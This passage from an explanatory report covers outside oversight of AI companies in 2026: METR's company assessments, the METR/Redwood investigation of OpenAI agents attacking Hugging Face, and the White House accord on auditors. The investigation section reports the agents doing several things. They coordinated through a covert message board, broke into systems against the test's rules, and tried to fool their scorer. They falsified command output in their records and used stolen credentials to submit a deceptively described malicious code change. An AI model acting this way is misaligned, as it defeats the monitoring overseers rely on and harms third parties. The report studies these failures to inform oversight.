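- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

The companies' right to withdraw could make the results look better than they should. If six companies had started and the two with the worst results had left, the public would have seen a report on the other four and might have taken it as typical of the industry. METR doesn't suggest that this happened, but readers can't rule it out.

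Without comparisons between the companies, readers can't use a verdict on all four together to check any claim a company makes in its own risk report that its monitoring is adequate. Each company presumably learned more from its private report. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026 and wants future assessments to have clearer rules on disclosure.

METR published a separate review of OpenAI's internal monitoring in October 2026 that found gaps, and OpenAI says it has since widened coverage.

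### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test in July 2026. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, to investigate how the agents had behaved. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on August 26 as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

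OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. It gave the investigators about 285 agent transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. This sample is useful for studying the attackers, but it can't show how many agents knew about the attack and didn't take part. The investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had compiled the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which it had already provided, chosen because the agents had used a particular message board.

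The message board was central to the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found they could leave messages for one another in a system for installing software. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

#### What the investigators corrected

In its first public account, on July 21, OpenAI said the models had broken in to get solutions to ExploitGym, the test they were taking, but METR found a more unusual motive.

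In ExploitGym, an agent must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Its designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and within hours of finding one another they worked out how to produce the flag for any task.

The agents didn't trust the shortcut of submitting improperly obtained flags, because they believed the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for it. They set out to fool the scorer instead, and most of those that gave a reason for attacking Hugging Face said they wanted to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never turned on the transcript check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first day and passed.

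OpenAI's account had some basis but was incomplete. In a shorter summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, says the agents' other reasons included finding solutions to specific tasks.

The correction matters because the two goals call for different precautions. If agents are only trying to get the answers, a company can block access to the answers. Agents that are trying to fool a scorer may tamper with the evidence, and in more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made the record show false output from a command. All the examples that METR found were small experiments and easy to notice, but even small successes are concerning because companies use these records to monitor their models.

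Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't publish the prompt it had given the agents. METR, one of the outside investigators, didn't publish the prompt either, but it did report a detail missing from OpenAI's own 37-page report. The instructions clearly told agents to use only the specified weakness, so the agents had been told that what they did was against the rules of the test.

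#### What they left untested

OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration up to July 13. Some of the company's most important claims fell outside those limits:

- **How OpenAI found out.** OpenAI wrote in July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Its later timeline, as Forlini describes it, has Hugging Face disclosing the break-in on July 16 and an OpenAI monitoring tool raising an alert on July 19. California alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. METR's terms excluded OpenAI's own investigation process, so its report can't settle this.
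- **What the agents damaged.** In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that the activity had no impact on its customer data or products. METR didn't see that report before publication and didn't check its claims. OpenAI had also brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its understanding of what the models did on its network and on Hugging Face's.
- **What happened next.** The agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13. METR didn't investigate that, or the message boards that agents had been using in training since May.
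- **Whether the fixes will work.** METR didn't assess OpenAI's plans to prevent another attack.

California's lawsuit depends heavily on questions METR couldn't examine, such as how closely OpenAI was watching its agents. Outsiders did investigate the incident, but they didn't clear OpenAI of what the state alleges.

The evidence was also limited within the agreed scope. METR couldn't run the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The investigators could read what the model had done but couldn't test whether it would have behaved differently under other conditions, such as with a solvable task.

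There was also far too much material for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, although the same model had supplied the other 5% of the attackers. METR found that Sol's analysis often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR didn't catch Sol lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed if Sol had.

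The message archive may not have been complete either. OpenAI copied it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages but couldn't rule it out.

#### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. It allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others, and they changed some of the wording, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report noted it. One such note concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the research model.

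METR also admitted that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in after future incidents, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It still stood by its conclusions.

Some readers thought these terms defeated the purpose. In comments on a repost of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong, one wrote that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse to let the investigators return. Another objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. Several still praised the investigators' work. One suggested giving a neutral body the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and passing laws to compel companies if necessary.

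The objection applies more to what the report leaves out than to what it contains. OpenAI had little to gain from publishing that its agents had tampered with their own records, or that its first account of their motive was incomplete, so these findings are probably reliable. Readers can infer very little from the absence of criticism on other subjects, because OpenAI decided which subjects the investigators could cover. Public investigators with legal powers would solve that problem, but nobody with such powers had examined the agents' reasoning by late August. Without METR and Redwood, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of that reasoning.

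### The White House accord

The companies' next outside checks may come from auditors they have promised to hire. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Later lists of the companies include SpaceX in place of xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 White House pledge, aren't among the six.

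Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They should cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
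2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although it leaves open turning the measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding". Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty under the accord for missing a deadline.

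The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How much authority the team has |
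| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The audit standard, when the work must finish and whether the public sees the results |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How long the timeline can be |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How strict they are, and whether all six companies use the same ones |
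| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | What follows if the committee doesn't meet |

The auditors' deadline comes a month before the deadline for the standards, so an auditor who starts in December may have nothing definite to check the controls against. The early start could let the auditor point out weaknesses while the company is still writing its standards. But an auditor who helps write them will later have to judge its own advice.

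The board committees may also meet too early. If a company hires its auditor on the last permitted day, the committee's target date is only 31 days later, which might be enough time for an audit at the lowest assurance level but not at the next one up. Stan notes that the companies have no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet every date in the table before its auditor had reported anything.

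The description of the auditor's task has also changed slightly. In September, the auditor was to assess whether the controls were working. The December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes an auditor hired "to monitor model safety". That could mean only running tests on a model, which would be less than an audit. The companies may not intend any change, but their contracts with the auditors will have to define the task.

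The accord's largest gap for outsiders is publication. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the December deadlines requires a company to publish the findings or even name its auditor. From January 2027, a watchdog could check whether each company had announced an auditor and a roadmap, but it would need published reports to learn whether the auditor had found anything wrong.

### The case for and against the accord

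Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*), who heads an assessment firm, objects that the companies have promised independent assessments without defining who is qualified to make them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different levels of scrutiny. One might hire a firm that had helped to design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favourable report. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of business relationships before the work begins, and independent reviews of the assessors' quality.

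Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter qualifications could bring it business and keep out competitors. A small research group with deep knowledge of AI models might fail an accreditation test designed for accounting and security firms. Desai partly allows for this by arguing that audits need both technical evaluators and assurance professionals. Her main objection doesn't depend on Schellman's commercial interest, since the accord leaves these terms undefined.

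The government may let AI companies set their own safety and security standards. Clayton could allow industry leaders to form an organisation for this purpose, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Common standards would make audits easier to compare. But the companies would be writing the rules for their own inspections, and would have little reason to include a test that several of them expected to fail.

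Supporters see self-regulation as the accord's main strength. Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and his AI adviser David Sacks said they were accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The vice president defended working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The task force has been firmer at times, and in October it told companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

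The supporters' best argument is speed. The audits that Illinois requires don't begin until 2028. If the six companies keep their promise, they will have auditors a year earlier and nationwide. The accord also commits companies to give auditors' reports to an independent board committee, which could make it harder for managers to hide a bad result.

The companies make a different argument, about trust. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies earn trust through safety. That is a good reason to hire auditors and also to publish their findings, because a report that only the board reads can't do much for public confidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but told reporters that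 it was only "a start".
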